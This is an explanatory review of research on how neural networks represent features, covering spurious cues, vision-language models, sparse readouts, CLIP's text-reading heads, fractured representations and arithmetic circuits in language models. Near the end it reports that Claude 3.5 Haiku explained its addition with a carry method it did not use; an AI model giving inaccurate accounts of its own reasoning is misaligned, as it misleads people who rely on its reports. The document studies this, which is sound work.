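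Even when the features are good, a new readout depends on data in which the cue fails often enough. Some earlier studies had found improvements without balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why, and found that a new readout does not improve on ordinary training if the held-out data have the same mix of groups as the training data. They had first suspected that training collapses the activations for each class towards an average dominated by the most common group, and that this does not affect held-out images, but they found no sign of such a collapse on four standard datasets within the usual training time.

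One of the methods they examined balances the groups without group labels. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct class, and also adjusts for class size. If $\gamma = 4$, an example with $p = 0.2$ counts about 20 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$. If the exceptions make up 5% of the data and are the examples with low probabilities, their total weight roughly equals that of the rest. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to this balancing.

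The held-out exceptions also have to resemble those in the data the network is later used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested last-layer retraining after changing what the rare groups looked like, and worst-group accuracy fell substantially on digits with misleading colours. Most of the methods compared also lost accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species in the rare group changed.

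### Image encoder or language model?

A similar dispute concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. An image encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the picture into activations. A language model then produces the answer from these activations and the question. The language model therefore acts as a very large, nonlinear readout of the encoder's representation.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) traces simple visual errors to the encoder. Its test uses 150 pairs of pictures, chosen because CLIP encodes them almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) while DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, encodes them quite differently (below 0.6). Each pair has a question about a visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the 2023 models tested scored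 below that. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as direction, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP encoders helped with only two of them. For two models that use CLIP, accuracy on each type correlated with CLIP's own accuracy at above 0.7. With only nine types, this correlation is fairly weak evidence that the encoder caused the errors.

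The codes for two pictures can have a high cosine and still preserve the difference between the pictures. Two codes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$ apart, and a readout that strongly weights the direction in which they differ could distinguish them. The language model also receives several hundred codes for different parts of the picture, which may contain details that a single code for the whole picture leaves out.

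An experiment in the same paper also suggests that the encoder was not the only problem. Adding DINOv2's codes to those of CLIP raised the score of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, from 6.0% to 16.7%. But LLaVA-1.5, a later version with a newer language model and more training data, scored 24.7% with CLIP alone, and adding DINOv2 raised this only to 28.0%. Changes outside the encoder therefore seem to have helped more than adding DINOv2 did.

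Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with direct readouts of the models' own visual encoders. On tasks such as judging depth, or finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another, the direct readouts did well and the full models did little better than chance. When they probed the visual representations at every layer, accuracy stayed close to the encoder's, so the information had reached the language model. Optimising the prompt helped somewhat but did not close the gap. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

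Both accounts can be right, because the two papers used different tests. *Eyes Wide Shut?* selected pictures that CLIP encodes poorly, while Fu and colleagues used tasks that the encoders could solve. Neither test measures what share of a model's ordinary errors comes from the encoder rather than the rest of the model.

Later work mostly supports the view that models have visual information they don't use. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information for dividing a picture into objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models compared objects much better when the objects had names, even though probes found enough information in the activations for both named and unnamed objects. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. The language model may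 be comparing names instead of pictures.

The language model can also make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three models built on CLIP and limited how parts of a picture could exchange information within the visual representation. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. It is therefore hard to tell which component caused a wrong answer without testing both.

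Much of this evidence comes from probes, which can find information that a model doesn't use. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can also overstate how much a model's representation depends on the image, unless researchers remove the image as a check. Interventions give stronger evidence. Liu (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, reports that masking images to highlight the regions that deeper layers attend to improved accuracy in four model families without training. Those layers had already located relevant evidence, and highlighting it changed the answers.

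### Sparse readouts

When a readout combines thousands of features, it is difficult to find the one that caused a particular mistake. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations before its readout, and each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes has a weight for every one of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the representation fixed and fitted a readout that uses only a few features per class. They did this by adding a penalty on the weights $\beta$:

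$$\lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big).$$

The second term, the sum of the absolute weights, sets most weights to exactly zero. About 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. The one Wong and colleagues chose to study reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the usual readout.

Looking only at the largest weights of an ordinary readout would not have worked as well. Its accuracy was 58.5% using only the ten largest weights per class and still 55.2% using only the rest, so the evidence was spread widely. The sparse readout's accuracies were 69.8% and 10.8%. Its shorter lists also helped people predict what the network would do. People saw five features for an unnamed class and picked which of three pictures the network matched best to it. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse readout and 36% with the ordinary one,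 where chance was 33%.

People then described the pattern behind each feature and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues tested some of the spurious patterns by editing pictures. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse network's answer to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". Some of these edits also fooled the ordinary readout.

The researchers could correct more than 30% of the sparse network's errors on ImageNet by setting a single feature to zero in each case. People who looked at these pictures thought the feature's pattern was present 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. Many of these features seem to have detected something real, but the network treated it as strong evidence for the wrong class.

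A sparse readout is a new classifier, so it may make different mistakes from the original network. Wong and colleagues checked both in one case, a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop it from treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse readout showed that the model now treated them as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version classify 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The figure was 62.2% with the original readout, so the original network had the problem too.

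### When a written label overrides the object

If someone writes "banana" across a picture of another object, CLIP may classify the picture as a banana. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this mistake to particular components in CLIP encoders of several sizes.

These encoders are vision transformers with an extra position that summarises the whole picture, in addition to the positions for the patches. Attention heads copy information from the patches to the summary, which CLIP then compares with descriptions of the classes. The researchers wrote a wrong label on each picture and fitted probes to the summary at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. At the last layer, probes identified the word more than 99% of the time.

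To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention to the patches that fell on patches containing text. They switched off the heads one by one in order of this score, blocking only what each head added to the summary. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading labels, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point.

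The final selection never included more than 10.1% of a network's heads. Without these heads, accuracy on a version of ImageNet with misleading labels rose by up to 22 percentage points, and accuracy on the ordinary pictures fell by less than one. On other test sets with misleading text, the gain reached 31 points. The largest loss on ordinary pictures was 1.7 points, for one network classifying types of aircraft.

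In another test, the researchers left the heads switched on but made them attend more to the summary itself and less to the patches. The more they did this, the less effect the written labels had. The training data, weights and class descriptions stayed the same, so changing the representation was enough to change the answer. The refitted readouts suggest that the representation is not at fault, but this test is more direct evidence that it is, because the researchers edited the activations themselves.

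The heads are useful in some settings, though, because they detect text that is really in the picture. A system that has to read road signs or packaging needs them. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited networks for applications where the risk of manipulation through text outweighs the benefit of reading it.

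## Do networks learn one concept as many disconnected pieces?

Refitting a readout or switching off an attention head can show whether a network has a feature and uses it, but little about how the network computes it. A network could recognise cows in pastures with one set of weights and cows in barns with another, and neither set might respond to a cow on a beach. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to organise networks in this way, and that large models with excellent scores may have the same flaw.

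### Fractured, entangled, unified and factored

A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. For example, a network might add numbers with one set of weights in physics problems and another in calculus problems. If further training improved its addition in calculus, its addition in physics would stay the same. A representation is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

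Ideally, a representation would instead be unified and factored. A unified representation encodes each concept once and reuses it wherever it applies. A factored representation keeps independent concepts separate, so that one can change without affecting the others.

For example, suppose a network draws two eyes on a face, and $x$ is the horizontal distance from the middle, negative on the left. The network could compute

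$$f(x) = w\,g(x^2),$$

where $g$ is large only where the eyes belong. Since $x^2$ is the same on both sides, the single weight $w$ controls both eyes. Another network could use a separate function for each eye:

$$f(x) = w_1\,g_L(x) + w_2\,g_R(x).$$

If all three weights are 1, the two pictures can be identical. Raising $w$ to 1.5 brightens both eyes, but raising $w_1$ to 1.5 brightens only the left eye, so the second representation is fractured. If $w_1$ also changed the shape of the jaw, the representation would be entangled as well.

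Kumar and colleagues expect this to do the most damage where training data are sparse. A network that has learned addition as many local rules, rather than one general rule, may have no rule that fits an unfamiliar kind of problem, and entanglement may add unintended side effects. They also expect such a network to be worse at producing new variations on what it has learned and at learning new things later. They use the term "representational optimism" for the opposing belief that good representations develop by themselves as models and datasets grow.

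### Two networks that draw the same skull

The researchers used very small networks that each draw one picture, so that they could see a network's whole computation. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network at every position produces the picture. Each hidden unit also has an activation at every position, so the researchers could draw every unit as a picture too.

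The units use several activation functions, including a sine wave and a bell curve. A unit that applies the bell curve to $x$ gives the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so units that build on it can draw both halves of a symmetrical object with the same weights.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The site then made random changes to the parents' networks, such as altering a weight or adding a unit, and showed the resulting pictures. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. The site set no target. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps and later resembled a face with eyes and a mouth, before becoming a skull.

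For the second network, Kumar and colleagues trained a copy to reproduce the finished skull. Gradient descent failed on the bred network's irregular wiring in all three attempts, so they converted the network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They gave the layered network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The resulting skull looked the same as the original.

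The hidden units looked very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones. Different units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network contained only 24 distinct activation patterns. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull did not match in any of the 12 layers before the output. Many units showed fine, irregular patterns that resembled no part of a skull.

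The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network usually broke the symmetry and distorted the whole image. The researchers chose examples that showed both networks at their best, and also published all the other examples. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network moved only the stem, while weights in the trained one that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

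Networks with only ReLU activations also had irregular patterns, which cancelled out at the output. Because they cancelled out, training did not push the network to remove them. This cancellation could explain why changing a single weight did so much damage. Suppose two units carry the same irregular pattern at strength 10, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The pattern is absent from the picture, but raising one of the two weights by 5% makes it appear at strength 0.5.

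### Could the order be hidden?

The trained network may be orderly in a way that pictures of single units don't show. Features can lie along directions that combine many units. If a rotation $Q$ turns a layer's activations $h$ into $Qh$, and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $WQ^\top$, the next layer receives the same sums:

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh.$$

Both descriptions are equally valid, and one might look tidy while the other looks chaotic.

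Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they found the directions along which each layer's activations varied most, and drew those instead of the units. The pictures were slightly more orderly, but still much less orderly than the bred network's. Second, they changed a random column of a weight matrix along a random direction, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways and stayed symmetrical, while the trained one became distorted.

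These checks make hidden order less likely but do not rule it out. A random direction mixes almost all the features in a layer. If the trained network had some symmetrical directions among many irregular ones, a random change would affect both kinds and still spoil the picture.

The comparison also relies largely on people's judgement of how orderly the pictures look. For symmetry, a number that does not depend on the choice of directions would be possible. After subtracting the average activations, one could calculate the symmetrical part of a layer and its share of the total variance:

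$$h_s(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h(x,y) + h(-x,y)\big), \qquad S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_s\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2}.$$

A perfectly symmetrical layer has $S = 1$, and one whose two halves are unrelated has an $S$ of about ½. Rotation preserves all lengths, so it doesn't change $S$.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other 2026 studies of networks that draw pictures. In an undergraduate thesis on measuring and reducing fracture, Kevin Xu applied image-analysis measures such as total variation to the networks' activations. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for fine, irregular patterns. Do and colleagues studied how a network's depth and the sparsity of its connections affect the quality of its representation.

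### Why the bred network might be more orderly

Gradient descent is only one of several differences between the two skull networks. The bred network started small and grew, while the trained one was full size from the start. The bred network also developed through a series of simpler pictures chosen by people, who tend to like symmetry. They may also have kept breeding from networks whose offspring varied in pleasing ways, which would directly favour an orderly representation.

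In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. The number of units is only an indirect sign of fracture, but the result suggests that a fixed target can lead to needlessly large networks even without gradient descent. Accordingly, Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent always produces fracture.

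They think the order in which a network learns concepts may matter most. A network that learns symmetry first can draw both halves of a face with the same weights. A network that learns the halves separately would have to merge them later, which is harder. Language models learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so training may reward separate tricks for the sums in calculus before the model's general arithmetic is reliable enough to use.

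The skull experiment doesn't show that fracture causes mistakes, because neither network makes any. The second network was trained on every pixel of the picture, so there were no held-out inputs on which it could fail. Also, an adversarial example or an unfamiliar background changes a network's input, not its weights, so a network that is sensitive to changes in its weights need not be sensitive to either.

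### Pencils, chickens and extra thumbs

To find evidence about large models, Kumar and colleagues looked for tasks that a model could do in one context but not another. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, two sums with the same numbers. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials when asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 in all three trials when asked for the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

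In tests in April 2025, GPT-4o correctly replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list of seven in all three trials, but failed all three when asked to do the same with the words of "I am coming for tomorrow that way". GPT-4o's image generator was also asked for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb. All three published pictures are wrong, each in a different way. The generator succeeded every time when the prompt said "man" instead of "ape".

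They argue that these models had the necessary ability, since they used it in one context, but had learned it in a form that did not carry over to the other. This would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit other explanations.

Three trials per prompt are very few. If a model gets three of six trials right, all three successes will fall under the first prompt by chance one time in 20. Repeating a prompt also shows only how much its answers vary. To show that GPT-3 added objects and animals differently, researchers would need to test many kinds of objects and animals and many different numbers.

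The two replacement tasks differ in grammar as well as subject. Hardly any word except "I" fits before "am", so following the instructions exactly produces an ungrammatical sentence, whereas any list of numbers is acceptable. In two of GPT-4o's three answers, the only mistake was changing "am" to "are". Kumar and colleagues interpret this as entanglement between grammar and following instructions. But the model could have one good procedure for replacing items in a list and then a strong tendency to correct the grammar. A list of seven unrelated words would be a better comparison.

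GPT-3's mistake could also have come from entanglement without fracture, with a single adding procedure receiving the wrong numbers. If the word "geese" somehow contributed an extra 1, the procedure would correctly add 3, 2, 4 and 1 to get 10. The image generator may have trained on photographs of people with an extra thumb, but not of apes with one. It could then have learned what such human hands look like without learning any general concept of adding a thumb.

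GPT-4 no longer made the counting error. According to Kumar and colleagues, it may have learned one general method of adding, or enough separate methods to cover the common cases. Right answers are therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, although wrong answers support it, and only examining a model's internals can settle the question. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues in which a more recent model, GPT-5, followed instructions 18.3% less well when prompts were changed without affecting their meaning. Like the examples from GPT-3 and GPT-4o, this shows that the model behaves inconsistently but not why.

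### Tidy activations from untidy rules

Researchers have found more direct evidence inside a transformer trained on the game Othello. The transformer saw only lists of legal moves, yet its activations encoded the state of the board. Later analysis found that it updated this encoding with many narrow rules. For example, one rule changed the owner of three particular squares if the last move was on A4 and two neighbouring squares were occupied. A person would apply one rule about captured pieces across the whole board. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with collections of heuristics.

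A network can therefore have an orderly pattern of activations and still compute it in disconnected pieces. A researcher who used a probe to find the state of the board would miss this fracture in the weights.

If fracture causes mistakes, it could help explain errors on images with unfamiliar backgrounds. Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture may be linked to shortcut learning, but they do not test this. The Waterbirds experiments provide some evidence against the simplest version of the fracture explanation, because a network trained only on birds in their usual surroundings still recognised them on plain grey. However, the network's earlier training on ImageNet may explain that result.

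A more unified representation might not protect a network against adversarial examples. In the theoretical setting that Li, Pan and colleagues analysed, a network with one combined detector for several clusters was easier to fool than one with a separate detector for each. This counts against unified representations only if the clusters belong to one concept. Pictures of cats and cars may share a label in an artificial task, but they are different things, and a factored representation would keep them separate. It is less clear whether the front and side views of a car should count as one concept or two.

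### One country, several questions

Researchers can test whether a model uses the same representation in two contexts by copying activations from one context into the other. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) did this with geography puzzles in the language model Gemma-2-27B. Some puzzles gave examples such as "Sydney, Canberra" and "Nantes, Paris", followed by a new city. The model had to work out that the answer was the capital of the city's country, although the puzzle never named the country. Other puzzles started from a university or a landmark, or asked for the country's telephone code.

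The researchers ran the model on a telephone-code puzzle ending in a Canadian city and copied the activations of two attention heads into a capital-city puzzle ending in Florence. The model then gave a high probability to Ottawa, the capital of Canada. The copied activations must have carried the country rather than the telephone code, in a form that later layers could use to find a capital.

In one set of tests, the researchers copied Gemma-2-27B's activations from puzzles about universities and telephone codes into puzzles about cities and capitals. Before the change, the capital of the copied country typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's answers. Afterward, it ranked in the top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. The model therefore reuses at least part of one country representation for several kinds of question, which is consistent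 with a unified representation.

The model may also reach the answer by separate routes, since copying the two heads often failed to make the new capital the first choice. A 2-billion-parameter model from the same family had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism and was much less accurate. A representational optimist would expect this, but two models are little evidence of a trend. Countries and their capitals are also common in training data, whereas Kumar and colleagues expect fracture mainly where data are sparse.

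### Five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied artificial data for which they could calculate what a factored representation should look like. Five hidden processes ran in parallel, and each produced a symbol at every step. The transformer saw each combination of five symbols only as a single number from 0 to 431, with no indication that the number had parts.

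To predict the next number, the transformer has to keep track of what state each process is probably in. Take two processes with three possible states each. One way is to store a probability for each of the nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. If the processes are independent given the symbols so far, the probability of each combination is just a product:

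$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j).$$

Two numbers for each process are then enough, four in total. For $N$ processes that need $d_1, \dots, d_N$ dimensions, the two kinds of representation use

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \quad \text{(joint)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1) \quad \text{(factored)}$$

dimensions. For the five processes in the experiment, with three dimensions each, that is 242 for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one.

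Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. A joint representation should need 135 dimensions and a factored one 10. The count was about 100 before training and settled at 11. Their main transformer had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but they found that transformers with 480 dimensions also strongly tended to learn factored representations.

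Varying one process at a time tested whether the processes had separate directions. The activations for the five processes needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when counted together. These numbers would be equal if all the directions were at right angles, so the separation was close to perfect but not complete.

Training moved towards a factored representation even when this made predictions worse. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the numbers with random ones. Because the transformer couldn't tell which numbers were random, the best predictions required tracking how the processes were correlated, and a factored representation loses this information. At every noise level, the transformer's activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but later expanded when there was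 more.

Shai and colleagues see this as a reason for representational optimism. It does show that gradient descent can produce factored representations without being specially set up to do so. But the transformers were trained on data from processes that divide cleanly into parts, whereas the skull network was trained on a single picture. Nobody knows how cleanly the concepts in ordinary text or photographs divide.

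The experiment also tests factoring more directly than it tests unity. A second copy of one process along new directions would add about two dimensions, so large duplicates are unlikely if the total is 11 dimensions. Small copies could lie in the remaining 5% of the variance. The transformer could also compute tidy activations through a collection of narrow rules, as with Othello.

### Training networks towards regular activations

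If fracture causes mistakes, reducing it while keeping the data the same should make networks generalise better. Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis, developed a method that they call a unified factored organizer. It uses a second network, an autoencoder, which tries to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The main network trains on the loss

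$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\hat r_k - r_k\|^2 ,$$

where each $r_k$ is a list of $n$ activations, $\hat r_k$ is the organizer's reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when activations follow a regular pattern that is easy to compress. The researchers rescale the activations first, so the main network can't avoid the penalty just by making them all smaller.

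The organizer trains at the same time, but only on the activations it already reconstructs best. If it trained on all of them, it might learn to reproduce the irregular ones, and there would be less pressure on the main network to change.

Each list can contain one unit's activations across many inputs, or all of a layer's activations for one input. Sheppard and colleagues first tried both versions on the Picbreeder butterfly. In the successful runs, the hidden units were more symmetrical than after ordinary training, but the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Other runs, with an unlucky random start or poorly chosen settings, reproduced the butterfly badly.

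More regular units do not necessarily mean less fracture. The single-unit version produced many hidden units with nearly the same pattern, and such redundancy is one sign of fracture. These units may have appeared because similar patterns are easy to compress together. Changing single weights, as Kumar and colleagues did with the skull, would be a stricter test.

### Learning to divide in fewer steps

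The butterfly has no held-out inputs, so Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether the method improves generalisation on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

In one run with ordinary training, a transformer solved at least 99% of this task's training problems within 1,000 steps, but almost none of the new ones for tens of thousands of steps afterwards. It solved the new problems after about 79,000 steps. Power and colleagues discovered this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. Later analysis of a similar network showed that the regular structure behind the solution forms gradually, long before accuracy on new problems rises. An organizer might therefore detect this structure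 early and strengthen it.

All the transformers in the main comparison also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and is known to speed up grokking. With weight decay alone, the transformers took a median of 98,000 steps over eight runs to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The table shows the medians with an organizer, along with the number of successful runs where fewer than eight succeeded within 150,000 steps. Attention weights determine how much information an attention head copies from each position in the sequence.

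| What the organizer compresses | Trained on its best reconstructions | Trained on all activations | Random, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs) | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's hidden units for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

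The fastest version needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, ordinary training took a median of 1,255,000 steps. The same organizer took a median of 11,000, but two of its eight runs had still not succeeded after 4 million steps. When the organizer compressed single hidden units without weight decay, only one run in eight succeeded.

Every run used the same training problems, so the problems alone can't explain the delay. Because the organizer acted on the activations, this result is better evidence that the representation plays a role than inconsistent answers to prompts are.

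It's less clear that the improvement came from reducing fracture. A random organizer that learned nothing about the transformer still cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000 in one version and 41,000 in another. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that compressing everything into two numbers may itself help, because it pushes the transformer to treat all problems similarly. The trained organizers were faster, so learning the regularities probably helped too. But the researchers measured how compressible the activations became, not whether the transformer had stopped using several mechanisms for the same operation.

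The comparison may also overstate the method's advantage. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the organizers by trial and error but used only one strength of weight decay. They chose it partly because it produced grokking reliably at around 100,000 steps. A different strength might have narrowed the gap.

Counting steps also leaves out the computation used by the organizer, which has to run and train at every step. The fastest version needs an input for each of the 9,312 possible problems, so it would be impractical for photographs or ordinary text, where nobody can list all possible inputs. Its layer sizes imply about 2.4 million weights, compared with about 0.4 million in the transformer it organizes. The version that compresses a layer's attention weights for one problem has only about 400 weights and still reduced the median to 13,000 steps, but it requires sequences of a fixed length in which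 each position always has the same role. Sheppard and colleagues have tested organizers only on small networks.

Penalties of this kind may also affect other failures. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sanyal and colleagues, who trained a linear model to reconstruct a network's activations and found that this made the network more robust. That penalty favours activations with few dimensions, which is not quite the same as favouring a unified and factored representation. A more direct test of the link to spurious cues would be to train a network with an organizer on Waterbirds and measure its worst-group accuracy.

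## Why do language models fail at spelling, arithmetic and reversed facts?

Sheppard and colleagues studied division in a small transformer trained only on that task. Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and they make elementary mistakes too. They have miscounted the letters in common words, added long numbers incorrectly, and failed to name a woman's husband after learning whose wife she is. Researchers have looked for the cause of these mistakes in the models' representations. A rival explanation is that models make mistakes when the right answer, or the task itself, is rare in their training text.

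### Letters the model never receives

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. For each number, the model looks up a learned set of values called an embedding, and it computes everything else from the embeddings. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two embeddings. Nothing in the token numbers indicates that "straw" contains one r and "berry" contains two.

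Developers could use single letters as tokens instead. As *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) points out, this would greatly reduce the number of possible outputs at each step. But the same text would take many more tokens, and the model runs once for each token it writes.

A model can still learn the letters in a token indirectly, for example from text that spells words out. To count the r's in "strawberry", it has to retrieve the letters of each token, find the r's and add them up. A probe could test whether a token's activations contain information about its letters. As with Huang and Chang's black shapes, though, a positive result would not show that the model uses that information.

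*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested whether models fail mainly because tokens hide the letters in a word. It forced the tokenizer to split the word in question into single characters and left the other words unchanged. The models did no better, and sometimes did worse. Models rarely encounter words in this form during training, so the unfamiliar input may have cancelled out some of the benefit of seeing the letters. Even so, tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

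The same paper cites a proof by Yehudai and colleagues that the size of a transformer's embeddings limits its ability to count letters. This may be because the directions for different letters' counts interfere with each other. But English has only 26 letters, while the embeddings of large models have thousands of values, so this limit probably does not explain mistakes in counting the letters of "strawberry".

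Other meanings of the question could also interfere with the answer. A reader's comment on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*, which announces an organisation that builds tools for inspecting models, describes an example. Llama, Meta's open model, answered that there were no "rs" in "berry". Transluce's interface showed active neurons related to Indian cities and to rupees, which people abbreviate as "Rs". When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This suggests that the model could find the answer but the currency meaning interfered. However, this is one reader's report about one word, and the comment does not mention a comparison with suppressing other neurons.

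This evidence is all from older models, so it does not show whether the leading models of 2026 still miscount. Made-up words would be a better test than "strawberry", which has become a well-known example. A model can avoid the problem without changing how it represents the word, either by writing the word out letter by letter and keeping a running count or by running a one-line program.

### Many narrow rules for one subtraction

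*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four open language models do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules, rather than one procedure that works for any two numbers, like the one children learn for subtraction.

To find which components of a language model matter for arithmetic, researchers gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and copied in activations from another, such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operation to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network raised the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right.

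Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets a higher score from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rule types they had defined in advance. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many problems because other rules also supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several relevant rules at once lowered accuracy much further, so the rules cause the correct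 answers.

A comparison of 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong found that neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model failed. Some neurons did not respond when they should have, and others supported the correct answer too weakly. The model did not lack rules for the problems it got wrong, which had more relevant neurons on average than those it solved.

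This looks like fracture, since the model divides one operation among many separate mechanisms. But a rule about answers that end in 8 can apply to thousands of problems, so it is much more general than a memorised sum. The four models also represent each number up to some limit (1,000 for Llama) as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one token per digit might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

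### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, also combines several partial answers. Researchers traced the sum 36 + 59 through it and found roughly these steps:

1. The model extracts the last digit and the approximate size of each number.
2. On a rough path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92".
3. On an exact path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
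4. The two paths combine. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

The model never carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, but when the researchers asked how it found the answer, it described the method taught in school, including the carried 1. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it computed the sum.

The researchers traced these steps in a simplified copy that reproduced the original model's activations imperfectly, so they checked the steps by changing features in the model itself. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size disturbed the rough path but hardly affected the last digit. The result of suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 fitted less well, because the answer became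 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest an answer ending in 2.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in other kinds of text, such as tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. In one reference, the model predicted a journal issue's year from its volume number, 36, and the journal's approximate start date. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model used the same feature for arithmetic problems and references, whereas a fully fractured model would have needed a separate mechanism for references.

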